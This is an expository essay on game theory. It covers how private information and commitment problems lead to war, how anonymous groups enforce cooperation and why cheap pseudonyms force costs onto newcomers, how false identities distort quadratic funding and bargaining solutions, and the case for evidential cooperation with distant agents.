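Private information and commitment problems are hard to separate in historical cases, since a dispute may involve both. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) separates them in the laboratory. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. But a shift in power can give players enough reason to fight on its own, so private information could still cause conflict when power is stable.

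Fearon's cases illustrate his theory but can't test it, since he discusses wars that happened and not similar disputes that ended peacefully. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many states have secrets and no higher authority to enforce their promises, yet they don't fight. In the example with A's demand for \$90, the same decision leads to peace 60% of the time and war 40% of the time, depending on something A can't see. If real crises work this way, his theory can't fully explain why one particular dispute led to war, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

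### What disclosure and verification can repair

When resolve is uncertain, the parties don't always need disclosure to find a deal they both prefer to war. In the example with the resolute and reluctant B, an even split is better than war for A and for either kind of B. But A expects \$66 from its gamble, so somebody would have to stop it from demanding more than \$50. Inspectors can count tanks, but they would be of little use here because they can't measure how much suffering a government is willing to accept.

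Compromise can fail when one side's strength is hidden. Suppose A and B could fight over \$100 in a war that costs each side \$10. B knows whether its chance of winning is 80% or 20%, but A considers both equally likely. A strong B expects \$70 from war and A expects \$40, so no single split of the \$100 gives both as much as they expect from fighting. Giving a strong B more than a weak one doesn't work either, because a weak B would claim to be strong. If A can't check B's strength, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee peace.

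If inspectors can verify B's strength, the problem goes away. A strong B can then settle for anything between \$70 and \$90, and a weak B for anything between \$10 and \$30. A strong B would have good reason to let the inspectors in, so A could treat a refusal as a sign of weakness.

Disclosure fails to produce a deal if B's strength depends on secrecy. Suppose B's 80% chance of winning relies on a surprise attack and drops to 55% once A knows the plan. After disclosure, A would give up at most \$65 to avoid a war, less than the \$70 that B expects from fighting if it keeps the plan secret. Fearon describes Japan's position before its 1904 war with Russia similarly. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army.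 But Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about that army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have reduced its chances.

Fighting can reveal strength too, though it may take a long time. Buyers and sellers who can make frequent offers tend to learn quickly what the other will accept. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) finds that wars can last quite long when the private information is about military capability, even if the two sides can exchange offers while they fight. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon, 2007) gives another reason for delay. If a rebel group accepts a modest offer, the government learns that the group is weak and may replace the offer with a worse one. A weak group therefore has reason to keep fighting unless the government can commit to its original terms.

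Disclosure doesn't help B in the two-year example, because everyone already knows that A will become stronger. Verification could help if the shift came from weapons, because A could agree not to build them and inspectors could check that it complied. If the shift came from a growing population or economy, A would have to compensate B in advance. It could give B all of this year's \$100 and another \$50 of its own, then take the whole \$100 next year. B would get \$150, more than it expects from war, and A would still come out \$50 ahead. But A would need to already own something worth \$50 to B that it couldn't take back once it was stronger.

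## Exchange among strangers who can change their names

Rebecca could end her deal with Christopher if he cheated, and a state at war usually knows who attacked it. Strangers who deal with each other online may not know who cheated them or whether they are dealing with the same person again. A group that can't identify its members can't single out the cheats. It also can't count its members, which is a problem for any compromise that gives each of them a say.

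### Punishing everyone because nobody knows who cheated

Suppose members of a group meet in random pairs, round after round, without recognising each other. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the partner gets −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the donation swap, but here a victim can't refuse to deal with the cheat again, because the victim can't recognise the cheat.

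Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to them personally. Members cooperate until they take part in a dishonest exchange, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. The cheating spreads and punishes the whole community, eventually including the person who started it.

Take a group of four, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan. If Alice cheats Bob, she gets 2. In the next round, there is a one-third chance that she meets Bob again, in which case both cheat and get nothing, while Carol and Dan go on cooperating with each other. Otherwise she meets Carol or Dan and gets another 2. Bob cheats the remaining person in that round, and from then on all four cheat. If each round has a chance $\delta$ of being followed by another, the later rounds are worth $W$ to Alice once they begin,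 where

$$W = \tfrac23 \times 2 + \tfrac13\,\delta W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{4}{3-\delta}$$

Cheating is therefore worth $2 + \delta W$ to Alice in total, and honesty is worth $1/(1-\delta)$. She does better by being honest if $\delta$ is at least about 0.69. If she always met the same partner, a $\delta$ of 0.5 would be enough.

The threat works only if victims carry it out. A victim might prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the infection and leaves more people to exploit later. With the payoffs above, Bob has no reason to do so. But suppose that cheating a cooperator yields 1.1 instead of 2, that the victim gets −0.1 instead of −1, and that $\delta$ is 0.9. After Alice has cheated him, Bob gains 0.1 by cheating in the next round, whoever he meets. If he cooperates with Carol instead, she stays trusting, and he may meet her again and cheat her in the round after that.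 This chance is worth 0.22 to him on average, so he doesn't carry out the threat.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, extended the argument by making the punishment milder. Suppose that after each round a public random signal, such as a lottery number, determines whether everyone forgives and starts afresh, with a two-thirds chance that they do. Bob now has less reason to protect Carol's trust, because it will probably return by itself. Protecting it is worth only 0.07 to him, so he cheats at once. Alice still has a reason to be honest, since cheating would gain her 0.1 but lose her about 0.18 in later rounds. Ellison found that such punishments don't require extreme patience and can withstand a little noise with little loss of efficiency. He also discussed versions without a public signal.

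Contagion is also fast because the number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first. In a group of a thousand people, cheating spreads from one person to most of the group in about ten rounds. A victim who waited to punish the cheat in person would usually wait far longer, because any two members meet only about once every thousand rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing others usually serves a victim's short-term interest, but this need not be true in other kinds of exchange. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, showed that community enforcement can work quite generally if the parties begin by building trust, with one side passing up chances to profit by cheating.

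Laboratory results suggest that group size affects cooperation. Anonymous groups of four have cooperated more than half the time. In groups of six and fourteen, people who met at random cooperated much less than people who kept the same partner. Contagion takes more than twice as long to reach everyone in a group of fourteen as in a group of four, so a cheat can profit for longer. But the groups of four also expected to play for longer and had less to gain by cheating, so size may not fully explain the difference.

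### A few people who always cheat

Contagion has an obvious weakness, which Ellison himself pointed out. If one "crazy" member always cheats, the infection never ends. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that in large anonymous groups no other strategy does much better. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- Payoffs are anonymous, so what a member gets depends on their own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who those others are.
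- Some members may be committed to cheating whatever happens.
- The number of committed cheats is hard to predict, so that any given number is about as likely as the next one up.
- In any round, someone who cheats does better than someone who cooperates, by at least some fixed amount.

As such a group grows, its rational members come to cheat almost all the time in every equilibrium, however patient they are. This holds even if everyone can see everything the others do, because they have no way to punish one person in particular.

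To see why, suppose a rational member starts to imitate a committed cheat. The group then behaves just as it would if she followed the rules and one more of the other members were a committed cheat. If 101 committed cheats are about as likely as 100, the group can't respond to the difference in a way that lowers her earnings much, so she earns about as much as the committed cheats do. But they earn more than the rational members whenever the rational members cooperate. In equilibrium, a rational member can't gain much by imitating them, so the rational members can't be cooperating often.

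The proof also gives a limit for groups of a particular size. If each member independently has a 1% chance of being a committed cheat, and the payoffs are the original ones, rational members can cooperate at most about 16% of the time in a group of 10,000 and at most about 1.6% of the time in a group of a million.

The condition about hard-to-predict numbers is mild, but it can fail. If everybody knew that the number of committed cheats was even, for example, an odd count would reveal an imitator. The theorem also doesn't apply in full if the expected number of committed cheats stays at about one as the group grows. And it assumes that people meet more or less at random. With the payoffs above, it still holds if some pairs are up to about 40% more likely to meet than others, but cooperators who mostly met each other could do as well as the cheats.

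Committed cheats need not be malicious. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their argument to firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high, where the cheats may simply be firms that don't know about the agreement and compete as usual. In a standard model of this kind, the industry's total profit falls to zero as the number of firms grows, which benefits customers.

The problem disappears in pairwise exchange if members can recognise their partners before acting. Each member can then treat every partner separately and stop cooperating with anyone who cheats them, so committed cheats do no further harm. But this again relies on meeting the same person. With the original payoffs, cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 at each later meeting with that partner, so honesty is the better choice only if the game is expected to last at least as many rounds as the group has members, or a million rounds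 for a group of a million.

Cooperation can also fail when people can recognise each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, consider large groups whose members can reward and punish each other individually. If some members are committed to never contributing, the group cannot provide a public good voluntarily, even with targeted monetary rewards.

### Why newcomers have to pay

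In pairwise exchange, a public record could replace personal experience, since members could punish people for cheating others. But a record is useful only if people keep their names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a group in which everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free. Members meet in random pairs, with the original payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the members.

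If names were permanent, members could cooperate with everybody except those who had broken the rules in the previous round. This sustains full cooperation as long as no more than half the group leaves each round. If members can change their names at will, a cheat can gain 1 and return in the next round as a trusted newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating permanently after a single offence, but then one malicious member or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

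Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer who meets an established member has to cooperate, and the established member cheats them with probability $q$. Everyone else cooperates. In a large group where mistakes are rare, an established member then expects $1 + \alpha q$ per round, because they sometimes collect dues. A newcomer expects $1 - 2q(1-\alpha)$ in their first round. The difference is $q(2-\alpha)$, and a cheat who changes names will suffer it only if they are still around in the next round, which has probability $1-\alpha$. Since cheating gains 1, the dues deter it if

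$$q \ge \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

If a tenth of the group leaves each round, established members have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. A newcomer's first round is then worth about −0.05, compared with 1.06 for an established member.

Some of what newcomers lose goes to established members, and newcomers who stay can collect dues later. But each time an established member cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established member gains 1, so the pair loses 1. The group loses a fraction $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of what full cooperation would produce.

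| Members who leave each round | Share of newcomers whom established members cheat | Loss to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 11.1% |

Because honest newcomers have done nothing wrong, the group could try to avoid this loss by distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody appeared to cheat, but this would rarely help a large group. If 1,000 people each make a mistake 1% of the time, almost every round includes at least one mistake that looks like cheating.

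Friedman and Resnick prove that, in large groups where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than charging dues. Established members must earn enough more than newcomers to make a good name worth keeping, and having them cheat newcomers creates this gap with the least loss. When an established member cheats a newcomer, the pair loses 1 in total and the gap between them widens by 3. If two newcomers cheat each other instead, the pair loses 2, and each falls behind the established members by only 1. A probation period in which newcomers deal with each other for low stakes is therefore more wasteful than one in which they hand something over to established members.

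Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in various ways. Friedman and Resnick report that when strangers went online to trade cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send their card first. New sellers on the auction site eBay might have to accept lower prices. Distrust can also do damage that no compensation makes up for. In an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members, a girl who said she was 15 deceived the others for months. Many parents stopped posting after they found out. The group began to check that people really were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

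### Fees and names that people can get only once

An entry fee could replace the dues without waste, since somebody else receives the money. But a single fee can't suit everyone if some people are much richer than others. Suppose members stay for ten rounds on average, so taking part is worth about 10 units of utility to them. A dollar is worth 1 unit to poor members and a hundredth of a unit to rich ones. The fee has to be over \$100 to stop the rich from cheating and then paying to rejoin, but the poor won't pay more than about \$10. Sharing the fees among the members wouldn't fully solve this, because people who expected to leave early would get back less than they paid, and others might stay just to collect.

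Requiring real names would make cheats accountable, but people in a support group for AIDS patients may have good reasons to hide who they are. Even requiring people to register can have drawbacks. The Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* notes that contributors without accounts are a common source of vandalism, yet people who run online communities have disagreed for decades about whether to require accounts.

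Friedman and Resnick propose a name that hides a person's identity but that each person can get only once in a given community. They explain the procedure with envelopes. Alice types her new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks her signature, makes sure that she hasn't asked before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside. Alice can then show the sheet to the community, which knows that she has no other certified name, while the intermediary doesn't know which name she chose. Encryption can do the same job electronically. (Alice should wait a while before using the name, because the intermediary could otherwise guess that the latest name to appear belongs to the latest person who asked.)

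Other members would cheat anyone who showed up without a certified name, so everyone would want one. The group could then trust newcomers and recover almost the whole loss. The scheme still needs somebody who can tell real people apart. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggest "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in person receives a single online persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two.

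### When extra names bring extra money

Someone who uses several names at once can also distort decisions that depend on how many people want something. Quadratic funding, which matches donations with a sponsor's money, is a clear example. The total a project receives is

$$F = \bigl(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}\bigr)^2$$

where $c_i$ is what donor $i$ gives. If one person gives \$100, the project gets \$100. If 100 people give \$1 each, it gets \$10,000, of which \$9,900 comes from the sponsor.

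This generosity towards small donors is meant to make the project grow until a further dollar is worth exactly a dollar to the donors together. Let $S$ be the sum of the square roots of the donations. When donor $i$ gives a little more, the project's funding grows by $S/\sqrt{c_i}$ for each extra dollar. If the donor values a further dollar for the project at $v_i$, they will keep giving until $v_i S/\sqrt{c_i} = 1$, which means that $\sqrt{c_i} = v_i S$. Adding this up over all donors gives $S = S(v_1 + \dots + v_n)$, so the $v_i$ sum to 1. Donors who ignored each other's benefits would normally stop much earlier, as the residents who needed a sea wall did.

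But the formula counts names, so a person who divides \$100 among 100 false names also gets \$10,000 for the project, and can keep the money if the project is their own. In general, dividing a donation equally among $k$ names multiplies the funding by $k$. If the sponsor has a fixed budget, the extra money comes at the expense of honest projects. Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding for open-source software since 2019, has had to screen its donors for false accounts.

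Charging a fixed cost per name stops small frauds but leaves large ones profitable, unless the sponsor's money runs out first. This is because the reward grows with the square of the number of names, while the total cost grows only in proportion to it. Suppose a cheat pays \$5 to create each false name and gives \$1 under it. With $k$ names, the cheat spends $6k$ dollars and receives $k^2$. Six names only break even, but 100 names cost \$600 and bring in \$10,000.

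Even perfect identity checks can't stop a project owner from paying real people to donate. An owner could give \$2 to each of 99 strangers who may not care about the project, have each of them donate \$1 and keep the other, and then donate \$1 as well. The project would get \$10,000, and the owner would have spent \$199.

Organisers can also look for donors who act alike. When the formula is multiplied out, the sponsor's contribution is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair adding $2\sqrt{c_i c_j}$. A hundred donors form 4,950 pairs, and if each donor gives \$1, each pair adds \$2, for a total of \$9,900. The organisers could pay less for a pair of accounts that regularly support the same projects. This reduces what a cheat gains from false names that all give to the same few causes, but it also reduces the funding for 100 neighbours who really do need the same park, school and clinic.

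### Two people with the same values

Bargaining rules have the same problem. Treutlein imagines three players, of whom players 1 and 2 have the same utility function. By cooperating, the three can produce one extra unit of utility and divide it between the goal of players 1 and 2 and the goal of player 3. Players 1 and 2 each get the full benefit of whatever goes to their shared goal.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. Each player here could gain at most 1, so the solution sends half to the goal players 1 and 2 share and half to player 3's goal. Player 1 would have achieved the same without player 2. Treutlein thinks this split is wrong, because three players with three separate goals would have received a third each, so two of them together would have received two thirds.

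The Nash bargaining solution gives two thirds to the shared goal. If that goal gets $x$, players 1 and 2 each gain $x$ and player 3 gains $1-x$, and the product of their gains, $x \cdot x \cdot (1-x)$, is highest at $x = 2/3$.

Suppose that player 2 is only player 1 under another name. Player 1 then gains under the Nash solution by using a second name. With $k$ names, the Nash solution would maximise $x^k(1-x)$ and player 1 would get $k/(k+1)$, so nine names would get them 90% of the gain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, player 1 would get half however many names they used.

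If a rule gives every name equal weight, people can gain influence by inventing others who agree with them. But counting each set of values only once gives too little weight to real groups who agree. No rule can avoid both problems if it uses only a list of names and what each one wants, because two real people with the same values produce the same list as one person with two names.

Weighting people by the resources they contribute can help, since a false name adds none. Treutlein mentions a version of the Nash solution that raises each player's gain to a different power before multiplying. If that power is proportional to the player's resources, someone gains nothing by dividing their budget among ten names, and two people with equal budgets and the same values count for twice as much as one. But a person with ten times the money also counts ten times as much. In quadratic funding, if the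 result doesn't depend on how donors divide their money among names, 100 people who give \$1 each must be treated like one person who gives \$100, and the small donors lose the advantage that the formula was meant to give them.

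## Cooperating with agents nobody can contact

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which early writers called multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), an agent helps beings so far away that no message can ever pass between them. It doesn't know for certain that they exist, who they are, what they want or what they can do, and it will never learn whether they helped anyone. Its only reason to expect anything from them is that they may think as it does, which would make its own decision evidence about theirs.

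### Twenty letters

Oesterheld illustrates the reasoning with a small game, adapted from one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people get the same letter and must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to each other. Each C earns every other player \$2, and each D earns its sender \$5. The letter tells them that they all think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

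If everyone cooperates, each player gets \$38, and if everyone defects, each gets \$5. But whatever the others do, a player gets \$5 more by defecting, so under standard game theory each player should defect.

Suppose that Alice is one of the players and the other 19 are exact copies of her in identical rooms. They will write whatever she writes, so she can expect \$38 if she cooperates and \$5 if she defects. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality and compared it to arithmetic. Children who divide 507 by 13 in separate rooms don't influence each other, but a child who correctly gets 39 can infer that the other careful children will get 39 too.

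The players don't have to be copies. If Alice's cooperation raises every other player's chance of cooperating by $d$, cooperating is worth $38d$ dollars to her and costs her \$5. She should cooperate if $d$ is more than about 13 percentage points.

A player can't use this reasoning to exempt himself from cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to adopt a rule about Dennis. If they think as he does, each will exempt himself, and everyone will defect.

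Alice's choice also loses its value as evidence if she learns what the others are doing in some other way. In another of Oesterheld's stories, postal workers can predict people's replies almost perfectly. One of them tells Alice that 18 of the other players will defect and one will cooperate. She can learn nothing more about them from her own choice, so she defects and gets \$7 instead of \$2. The postal workers tell everyone something similar, and nearly everyone defects for the same reason. Hearing that all the others would cooperate would have done as much harm, because a player who knows this gets \$43 by defecting. The players would have done better to commit to cooperating before going to the post office, much as the farmers did better to pool their harvests before hearing the forecast.

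### A very large universe

Oesterheld applies superrationality to the universe beyond Earth. He doesn't expect it to matter much between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices can provide. We can see only the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us, and many cosmologists think that much more lies beyond it, perhaps infinitely much. If so, it probably contains agents who reason about cooperation as some humans do but have different values.

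Oesterheld gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which she values at 1, or create a thriving society that other agents value at 100. Far away, an agent who cares only about art and interesting things may live in a world that is full of them but also has a lot of suffering she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can take her own willingness to help as evidence that the other will help too.

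Nobody on Earth can expect to think exactly like a distant stranger, so these correlations may be very weak. An example from Treutlein shows why they could still be strong enough. In it, two sets of values are equally common, and every agent can produce either 3 units for its own values or 2 units for each set. Agents care about what happens to their values everywhere, not just at home.

An agent who cooperates gives up 1 unit. Each additional agent who cooperates is equally likely to share the first agent's values or not. If they share values, those values lose 1 unit, and if they don't, the first agent's values gain 2. Each additional cooperator therefore adds half a unit on average. If the agents' choices are perfectly correlated, cooperating produces an expected net gain when there are more than two other agents. If cooperating makes each of the others only 1 percentage point more likely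 to cooperate, there must be more than 200 others.

Oesterheld imagines a billion agents with a correlation of this size. If one agent cooperates, that is evidence that 10 million more will too, which is worth 5 million units in Treutlein's example. Agents whose decisions are unrelated to that agent's don't affect the calculation, because they will do the same thing either way.

A large number of agents strengthens the case for cooperating only if the correlation extends to agents with different values. In the same example, suppose that cooperating is more than twice as strong evidence about agents who share one's values as about those who don't. The expected loss from the first group then exceeds the expected gain from the second, however many agents there are.

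Some agents might even tend to do the opposite of what one does. Oesterheld doubts that this is common, partly because the members of a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If each agent can only cooperate or defect, and Alice always does the opposite of Bob, who always does the opposite of Carol, then Alice and Carol always do the same thing. Among $n$ such agents, the average covariance between two of them (a measure of how much their choices vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than $-1/(4(n-1))$, which is almost zero in a large group.

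A voter in a vote swap can gain by pretending to cooperate, but Alice can't fool distant agents this way because they can't see what she does. If she looks for ways to do less than her share, she has reason to think that similar agents are doing less than theirs.

An agent does not have to help the same agents who help her. She might benefit Bob's values, while Bob benefits Carol's and Carol benefits hers. Oesterheld therefore recommends helping even agents who could never benefit one's own values, as long as they are superrational too.

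A further difficulty is that if the universe is infinite and already contains infinite happiness and suffering, nothing anyone does seems to change the total. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, Lukas Gloor replies that this problem affects every moral theory that adds up value across the universe, so it is not a special reason to reject ECL. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, though he thinks an infinite universe is the most likely way for the universe to be large enough for ECL.

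### What the partners have to be like

ECL needs agents who reason alike but want different things. If good reasoning led everyone to the same values, they would have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld argues that being good at making decisions doesn't give agents better values. He imagines a donation game for 20 sadists who only want to torture people, and who receive time to do so instead of dollars. Under a sound decision theory, they would cooperate so that they all get more time. A moral person would want them to defect, because that would mean less torture. Oesterheld also mentions two real people, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both reject purely causal decision theories but have very different values.

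It is harder to say how similar the reasoning has to be. According to the CLR post, only differences that could affect the decision matter. It doesn't matter if one agent's button is red and another's is blue, or if one hopes to win apples and the other money. It may matter if one has far more at stake, since that agent might think harder before choosing. Two people who both like superrationality may differ in many other ways that affect their decisions, so the post suggests that very few pairs of humans are similar enough to cooperate on this basis alone. It suggests that such cooperation is more promising with agents elsewhere because there are so many of them.

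The partners also have to care about what happens far away. If someone's morality consists only of rules for their own conduct, nothing distant agents do can benefit them. Oesterheld thinks this requirement excludes fewer people than it may seem. Many people who would never kill or lie also want others to kill and lie less, and distant agents could help with that. But most people who would save a child from a nearby pond give little to help children in distant countries, so they may care even less about other galaxies.

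Agents also need some idea of what the others value. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so a helper who gets one detail wrong might produce almost nothing of worth. For example, a helper who didn't know that people get bored might repeat a single excellent experience forever. Oesterheld replies that people help each other all the time without a complete description of anyone's values, including their own.

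Finally, the agents must be able to do something useful for each other, and the exchange has to leave them all better off. These conditions conflict to some extent, because humans can guess most reliably at the values of beings who resemble them but have the least to gain from trading with such beings.

### How doubt reduces the gains

Agents who know nothing for certain about each other can still have probabilities. Treutlein uses these to turn ECL into a bargaining problem. Each of $n$ agents has a type, which describes its values and its situation. An agent knows its own type $t$ and gives each other agent a probability $p(t' \mid t)$ of being of type $t'$. If $u_{t',t}$ is what an agent of type $t'$ produces for the values of type $t$, an agent of type $t$ expects a utility of

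$$u_{t,t} + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\,u_{t',t}$$

The first term is what the agent does for its own values, and the rest is what it expects from everyone else. If $n$ is very large, the first term hardly matters, and the total depends almost entirely on how common the agent thinks each type is and what it expects each type to do.

Suppose there are two types with equal resources, and agents of both types think that any other agent shares their values with probability $p$. Each agent has one unit of resource, and the utility it produces for either type is the square root of what it spends on that type. If every agent spends a share $s$ on its own values and the rest on the other type's, the expected utility per agent is

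$$p\sqrt{s} + (1-p)\sqrt{1-s}$$

Acting alone means setting $s$ to 1, which gives $p$. The best choice of $s$ gives $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$, which is the same as $\sqrt{1-2p(1-p)}$. Because the two types are in symmetrical positions, this is also the Nash bargaining solution. The gain from cooperating, as a fraction of what agents would get alone, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-2p(1-p)}}{p} - 1$$

This is 41% if $p$ is 0.5, but only 5% if $p$ is 0.75 and 0.6% if $p$ is 0.9.

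The gain falls quickly because doubt reduces it in two ways, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease". As $p$ rises, an agent expects fewer agents of the other type. It also expects less from each of them, because each type devotes less to the other's values. The share that goes to the other type's values is half when $p$ is 0.5, a tenth when $p$ is 0.75 and about 1% when $p$ is 0.9.

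Logarithmic returns largely remove the second effect. Suppose each agent has a billion units of resource, and the utility it produces for a type is the logarithm of the number of units it spends on that type. At $p = 0.9$, each agent does best by spending a tenth of its resources on the other type. This lowers the utility it produces for its own type by only 0.5%, but gives the other type 89% of the utility that the whole billion units would produce.

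| Chance that another agent shares one's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and 100 units each | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

As resources grow, the logarithmic gain approaches $(1-p)/p$, or 11% when $p$ is 0.9. The case for ECL therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, which may be as hard to guess for distant agents as their values.

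A rare type can still gain from compromise. Treutlein also considers square-root returns when agents of both types agree that three quarters of all agents are of type 1. Under a version of the Nash solution that gives more weight to the more common type, type 1 gains about 23% and type 2 about 55%. But if each type thinks that three quarters of all agents share its own values, the gain is only 5%. Agents have some reason to think this, because their own values are their best evidence of which values tend to arise.

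Doubt about whether others reason similarly has the same effect as doubt about their values. Suppose Alice thinks that half of all agents share her values, and that 90% of that half reason as she does but only 10% of the other half do. Then nine tenths of the agents she can cooperate with share her values. If agents in the other half see their own position the same way, $p$ is in effect 0.9. With square-root returns, the gain falls from 41% to 0.6% of what these agents would produce for their own values alone. If only 1% of each half reasoned as she does, $p$ would still be 0.5 and the gain would still be 41%.

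### Partners who would do better without the others

An agent also has to decide whom to cooperate with. It could maximise a weighted sum of only some types' utilities, hoping that similar reasoners of those types will choose the same group. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if it is in the core, meaning that no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving.

The Nash bargaining solution can fail this test. In one of his examples, three players get 3 each if they act alone, and players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution for all three gives players 1 and 2 only 4.33 each and gives player 3 5.67, although player 3 does nothing for the other two. Player 3 could produce only half a unit for each of them, and would have to give up all 3 units it produces for itself to do so. Players 1 and 2 would therefore rather leave. The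 core does contain some outcomes, such as the one in which players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 keeps its 3.

This example casts doubt on Oesterheld's advice to help agents who can't help in return. The advice makes sense for a circle in which Alice helps Bob, Bob helps Carol and Carol helps Alice, because the circle breaks if Alice leaves Bob out. Player 3 doesn't help anyone, so players 1 and 2 lose nothing by leaving it out. They would have a reason to include it only if they followed a rule they would have chosen before knowing which player they would be.

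Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose any two of three people can decide how to divide \$300. If they divide it equally, two of them can take \$150 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of those two \$200 to change sides, and so on. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by agreeing on a different one.

When utilities are additively separable, meaning that what one agent does for another is worth the same whatever anyone else does, the answer depends on what the agents who leave expect the rest to do. In the earlier example with payoffs of 5, 5 and 15, player 3 lost 10 units because players 1 and 2 cooperated, though neither meant to harm it.

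If player 3 assumes the others will stay apart if it refuses a deal, its demand for 15 can't be met and the core is empty. If it expects them to make a deal with each other, the outcome with payoffs of 8, 8 and 5 is in the core.

Treutlein proves that, with additively separable utilities, the core is never empty if a group that leaves expects the outsiders to make whichever efficient deals among themselves are worst for the group. He doesn't need to assume that outsiders would hurt themselves to punish the group. But his proof covers only agents who know each other's utilities, and it doesn't determine which stable outcome they should choose. Agents who can't communicate would have to pick the same group and outcome independently.

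### Whether a choice is evidence worth acting on

Causal decision theorists reject the argument at the first step. They think a rational agent should consider only what its actions cause, and Alice's letter doesn't cause anyone else to cooperate. The best-known test of this view is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put \$1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that Alice would leave behind a visible \$1,000. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets her \$1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, but people who take only the closed box usually get the \$1 million. In a survey published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers would take both and about 20% would take only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

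A common argument against acting on correlations uses medical examples. In one from Yudkowsky, chewing gum helps protect people from dying of throat abscesses, but people who chew it die of them far more often than people who don't, because a gene causes both the abscesses and a habit of chewing gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Someone who refused the gum because chewers die more often would make their own death more likely.

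Oesterheld replies that the two kinds of correlation differ. A gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, while the players in the donation game reach the same answer because they follow the same reasoning. Some decision theories recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with similar agents. He adds that the gene presumably acts through a craving, so if Alice decides by reading the studies and thinking them through, her decision is little evidence of whether she has the gene.

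Another objection is that Alice's cooperation changes only her predictions about distant agents, not the agents themselves. The reply in the CLR post is that in a universe with fixed laws, flipping a light switch doesn't change what was going to happen either. This shows that being unable to change the future is no reason to ignore evidence. The reply won't persuade a causal decision theorist, though, because flipping the switch at least causes the light to come on.

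Causal decision theorists can accept superrational cooperation in some cases. If Alice hears today that someone will copy her tonight and make the copies play the donation game tomorrow, she can commit to cooperating before she is copied. Her commitment then causes all the copies to cooperate. This reasoning doesn't extend to agents in distant galaxies, because they are not copies of her future self.

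Someone who isn't sure which theory is right may still have a reason to cooperate. Treutlein cites an argument by William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and others that the large number of correlated agents makes the stakes much higher if evidence counts. In the example with a billion agents, cooperating loses 1 unit if only causes matter and gains about 5 million if evidence matters too. Even a one-in-a-million chance that evidence matters would then be enough to justify cooperating. Acting on such a small chance may seem reckless, and the argument assumes that a unit means the same thing under both theories. People who compare moral theories face a similar problem in finding a common scale.

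### What the choice is evidence of

Even people who accept this kind of evidence have to work out what it implies. In the donation game, everyone faces the same choice, so one player's cooperation is evidence that the others will cooperate. The three cake owners have different cakes and different tastes. If player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2, it isn't clear whether she should expect any vanilla cake in return, or how much. Oesterheld concedes that such asymmetries make the probabilities hard to assign. He proposes looking for the correlation in the rule that agents follow. If Alice decides to maximise a particular compromise utility function, she can hope that similar agents will maximise the same one, whatever actions that requires of them.

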